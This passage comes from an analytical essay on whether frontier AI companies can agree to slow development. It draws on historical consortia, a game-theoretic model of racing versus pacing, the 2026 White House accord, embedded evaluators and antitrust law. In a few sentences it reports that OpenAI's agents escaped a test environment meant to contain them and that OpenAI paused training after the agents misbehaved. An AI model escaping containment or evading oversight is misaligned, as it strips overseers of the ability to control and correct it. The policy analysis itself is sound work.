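| Chip roadmaps | Yes | Each company paid for its own work | Most of the industry | Large |
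| Human Genome Project | Yes | Governments and a charity | Laboratories in several countries | Little until 1998 |
| DNA moratorium | Yes | Everyone waited | A small field | Little until about 1976 |

Of the four factors, only a clear target separates the two AI programmes, which lacked one, from the rest. Both had a single funder and little internal rivalry, but this did not help because nobody knew which steps led to a thinking machine. The roadmaps worked even with many members and a large reward for being first, though they called only for companies to share a timetable. The moratorium called for people to give something up, and there the reward for being first mattered a great deal.

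Six cases can't prove much about four conditions. Famous programmes are also a biased sample, since people write histories of dramatic successes and failures and forget the committees that dissolved without notable results. Other cases could be less encouraging. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published. That field was also small, and its members could specify what to withhold, but the effort failed because one group wanted the credit and doubted that others would stay silent. The Japanese consortia are better evidence than any single case, because Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to include all of them, but they provide no evidence about restraint.

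### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Some parts of AI work have clearer targets than others. Companies spend as if they know how to make models more capable, but there is no agreed route to controlling systems much smarter than people, so a single crash programme for that would look uncomfortably like Strategic Computing. A consortium could now take on smaller, much better defined problems, such as removing instructions for weapons from training data or building tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

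If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each paid SEMATECH's maximum fee of $15 million, they would raise $45 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its whole first round. The fee would be a tiny expense for companies that spend billions on computing power.

The number of members looks favourable for coordination if one counts only the American companies at the frontier. SEMATECH also began with only American members, and turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988. It let foreign companies into some of its projects from 1995, when its members feared them less. An AI consortium could still do useful research without Chinese developers, but a limit on the pace of development would be much weaker without them, because they are only months behind.

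AI companies have a stronger incentive to be first than biologists did in 1974. Berg's colleagues risked losing some credit by waiting, while an AI company risks losing customers, investors and staff. Most biologists also depended on a few funders who could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies rely on sales and private investment. But a company that waits 60 days before using its newest model for research can keep using the old one, much as the biologists continued with other experiments.

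The biologists also ended their moratorium after seven months because they had found precautions that most of them trusted. They could weaken a bacterium so that it would die outside the laboratory, and check that it did. AI developers have no equivalent for their most capable models. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them.

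## Can rivals make an agreement and keep it?

Public funders could hold biologists to their promises, but no funder can do the same with AI companies. Unless governments step in, an agreement between the companies will last only as long as each one gains by keeping it.

### When restraint pays for itself

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when that happens. Two companies each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold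 until safety research catches up.

A company's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both companies earn more when they advance together. They earn money throughout the race, unlike the companies in Gan's model.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing company always goes at full speed. A pacing company that is behind races until it catches up. If it is ahead, it may race a little further, but it then pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches it. Two pacing companies that are level with each other follow the threshold upwards at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause first. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

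Suppose the two companies are level with each other and with the threshold, and each earns 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. They discount future money at a rate r, and the danger works like a further discount, because the profits may stop. If the danger is a constant λ a year, racing is worth 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ) to each of them. If both pace, their profits grow only at g(α − β) but they face no danger, so pacing is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

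r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. If the danger increases with distance above the threshold, the same condition holds for the effective hazard, the constant danger that would make racing worth the same.

If g = 0.4 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race and by 4% when both pace. Pacing lowers growth by 6 points, so it is better for both if the effective hazard is at least 0.06, or about a 6% chance of disaster a year.

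This condition compares both companies pacing with both racing, but each company decides alone. Below 0.06, either one can do better by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace would collapse. So 0.06 is also the lowest danger at which pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone. Racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the danger reaches (1 − g)α. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, that is 0.18, three times as high. A leader that held itself at the threshold for a year while its rival raced on would give up 0.6 units of capability, and with them roughly 18% of its later profits. Avoiding a year of danger justifies that loss only if the danger is at least as large.

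The table applies these numbers to four levels of danger, with r = 0.15. The values are multiples of one year's present profit. The last column concerns secrecy, discussed below.

| Danger a year if they race | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Racing only | None |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | 9 months |
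| 0.10 | 6.7 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | 3.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 9.1 | Pacing only | Any length |

In the two middle rows, both companies would be better off pacing but can get stuck in a race, because what each does depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced. This small loss is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit.

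The companies could sustain pacing without a contract if each paces as long as the other has always done so, and races forever once the other breaks away. The threat to race is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium, so carrying it out would not go against a company's own interest.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.7 would lower the two cutoffs from 0.06 and 0.18 to 0.03 and 0.09, because companies that follow a faster-moving threshold give up less growth. Gan found that extra safety work makes racing companies hurry more, so safety research may help companies more when they have an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, but real safety research needs staff and computing power that a company may prefer to use elsewhere.

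AI companies are also growing much faster than the example allows. If racing doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and pacing would pay only if racing carried at least a 34% chance of disaster a year. That threshold is too high, because the model assumes the doubling continues forever, which is impossible. But a boom still raises the level of danger companies will accept. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, however, and executives who also care about everyone else would accept restraint at a lower level of danger.

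In the model, rivals also have a reason to agree early, because even companies that would like to pace will race if the frontier is already far above the threshold. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have come too soon to teach anyone much, but one that comes too late may not hold.

### What secrecy does to an agreement

Companies can see each other's released models but not the ones still in development. In another version of the theoretical model, a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed period until it releases the result. A company can then break the agreement and race in secret. By the time its rival notices, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, because both have the same maximum speed.

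The last column of the table shows how long the hidden period can be before a company gains by cheating. With a danger of 0.07, pacing survives only if each company sees the other's progress within nine months, while with 0.10 it survives more than three years of secrecy. These lengths depend on invented numbers, but they show that inspection matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

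Secrecy is probably more harmful in real life than in the theoretical model, where a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Real developers use unreleased systems for research, which can extend a hidden lead. Hidden systems can also do damage. About 95% of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight.

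### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists five factors that make it easier for AI companies to be careful in the expectation that others will be too. Two of these are large shared gains if everyone cooperates and large shared losses if nobody does. Both seem to be present. The heads of several leading companies have said that a slower pace would be good for everyone, and a disaster at one company would probably bring harsh laws on them all. But the second factor depends on what people believe. Someone who thinks the warnings are a hoax, as President Trump does, will see little shared loss to avoid.

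The other three concern the risk of being cheated, and they look much worse. For an agreement to last, a company should lose little if it cooperates and the others don't. But the leading American companies are so close to each other that one that waits alone can quickly lose its place.

An agreement is also easier to keep if a company would gain little by cheating, though this condition is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues note that followers can learn from a pioneer's research and often do better than the pioneer, and imitation in AI is quick. But if each new model speeds up work on the next, a few months of cheating could bring a lasting lead.

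The last factor is trust, which is scarce. Musk took OpenAI to court, and Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of copying its models through thousands of fake accounts. Askell and colleagues suggest building trust through joint work on shared research problems and more outside oversight of development. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. That fits the middle rows of the table, where a company that expects its rival to race will race too.

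### What the companies and governments have signed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord describes four layers of control that a company with frontier models should have:

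- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord does not limit speed or set penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges it by the standards for a different kind of agreement, the terms companies negotiate with the government committee that reviews foreign investment. The law required those terms to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The article's writer, Connor Martin, used to negotiate them for the committee. The accord's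 signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. The one firm promise Martin finds is that they will meet regularly to set standards.

The accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, could punish companies that break public commitments. But the FTC would need to show that a company had broken a definite promise, and the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could choose a lenient evaluator, pass an easy test and still claim to have complied.

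Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed it either.

Governments have agreed on even less. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline might keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either side know whether the other was slowing down.

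On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a summit of allies. But nobody has signed the compact yet, and none of its four subjects is a limit on the pace of AI development.

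### Who could check

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy for secrecy. An outsider who sees a company's models before release can shorten or end the period when they are hidden. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR access like that of its own employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives the full access it promised, but praises both for letting evaluators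 in.

An agreement on pace would need only part of that access. Evaluators would have to confirm a few facts, such as when a company started a training run, how much computing power it used, and which models were doing research. They could report these without revealing how a company trains its models. METR has already gone further at Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

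The right to redact matters more than the right to delay. If an agreement can survive nine months of secrecy, a report that comes out a few weeks late does little harm. But a report without the date or size of a training run would be almost useless to a rival, and Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's most informative evidence once. METR is present in both companies, so if the two agreed, it could get round this by telling each only whether the other was keeping to a rule.

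Checking developers in other countries would be much harder. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei's plan for agreements with authoritarian governments would need verified compliance and international inspections, and calls this the most distant and speculative of the three steps.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways, as Holland & Knight explains. They condemn some agreements, including price fixing and deals whose only purpose is to limit output, whatever the reason for them. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise between rivals to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group.

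Antitrust law might prevent rival AI programmes from agreeing to limit competition, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court did not accept this as a justification for the ban.

Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position than companies that agree to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight thinks it would only partly cover a pacing agreement. American law is therefore more favourable to agreements on what to research than to agreements on how fast to go. Polanyi, by contrast, thought that people could stop science but not steer it.

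In September Amodei said the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. He said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

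Officials were unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the two would protect them from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was reportedly considering new guidance, and that companies can already ask it to review a plan in advance. The existing 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks helps with technical warnings, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates.

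Even a friendly government could not protect the companies completely. Martin thinks people could read Trump's signature on the accord as a sign that federal enforcers would not intervene, but private parties can also sue. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking lawyers whether a joint slowdown needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

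Two routes avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress limited the speed of AI development, as Amodei proposes, companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement. A company can also slow down by itself and hope that others follow, because the Sherman Act doesn't forbid rivals from reaching the same decision independently.

### Anthropic goes first

Anthropic tried the second route on 30 November. It postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He announced the 14-day wait for new models on the same day.

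Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are so close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is therefore a fair but mild test of whether a leading company will give something up without a rule. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, and its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have punished it. SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training uses only a small part of the big developers' computing power, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay. The 14-day wait is an even smaller sacrifice. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

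Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI answered within hours. It proposed shared limits rather than a matching delay. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested measuring progress towards those limits using perplexity, its closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better.

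OpenAI published its own progress on perplexity even though rivals could learn from it. But perplexity mainly tracks what a model learns in pre-training. Developers now get much of their progress from post-training, which can make a model far better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore leave developers free to make faster progress through post-training.

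OpenAI also cited its training pause in September, but that came two months before Anthropic's delay and followed misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents. The pause shows that a company will stop when something has gone wrong, but not that it will stop because a rival has stopped.

Embedded evaluators are a better example of a practice that spread. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI had announced its own arrangements by mid-November. But between those dates the White House accord called for outside evaluators, and OpenAI had to restore confidence after the attack on Hugging Face, so Anthropic's example may have been only one of several reasons for OpenAI's decision.

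### Signs that restraint is spreading

If a company that is behind speeds up while Anthropic waits, that doesn't prove that restraint has failed, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pacing company also races until it has caught up. The way to tell whether it is pacing or racing is to see whether it slows down once it draws level. The model has only two companies, however, and with five or six near the frontier, somebody will usually be catching up.

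Stronger evidence would be a rival giving up something comparable, such as six weeks of pre-training or the use of its newest model for research, without a law or an accident of its own forcing it to. Evaluators would need to confirm the dates, since a company could announce a delay it had already planned. It would also help to know whether the rival used the freed computing power for safety work or to make its models more capable in other ways.

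Anthropic's decision in January will matter as much as anything its rivals do. If they pull ahead before then and Anthropic starts training on schedule with its safety work unfinished, they could reasonably conclude that it will wait only when it has little to lose by waiting. If Anthropic extended the delay after losing the lead, its rivals would have a much better reason to believe its next promise.
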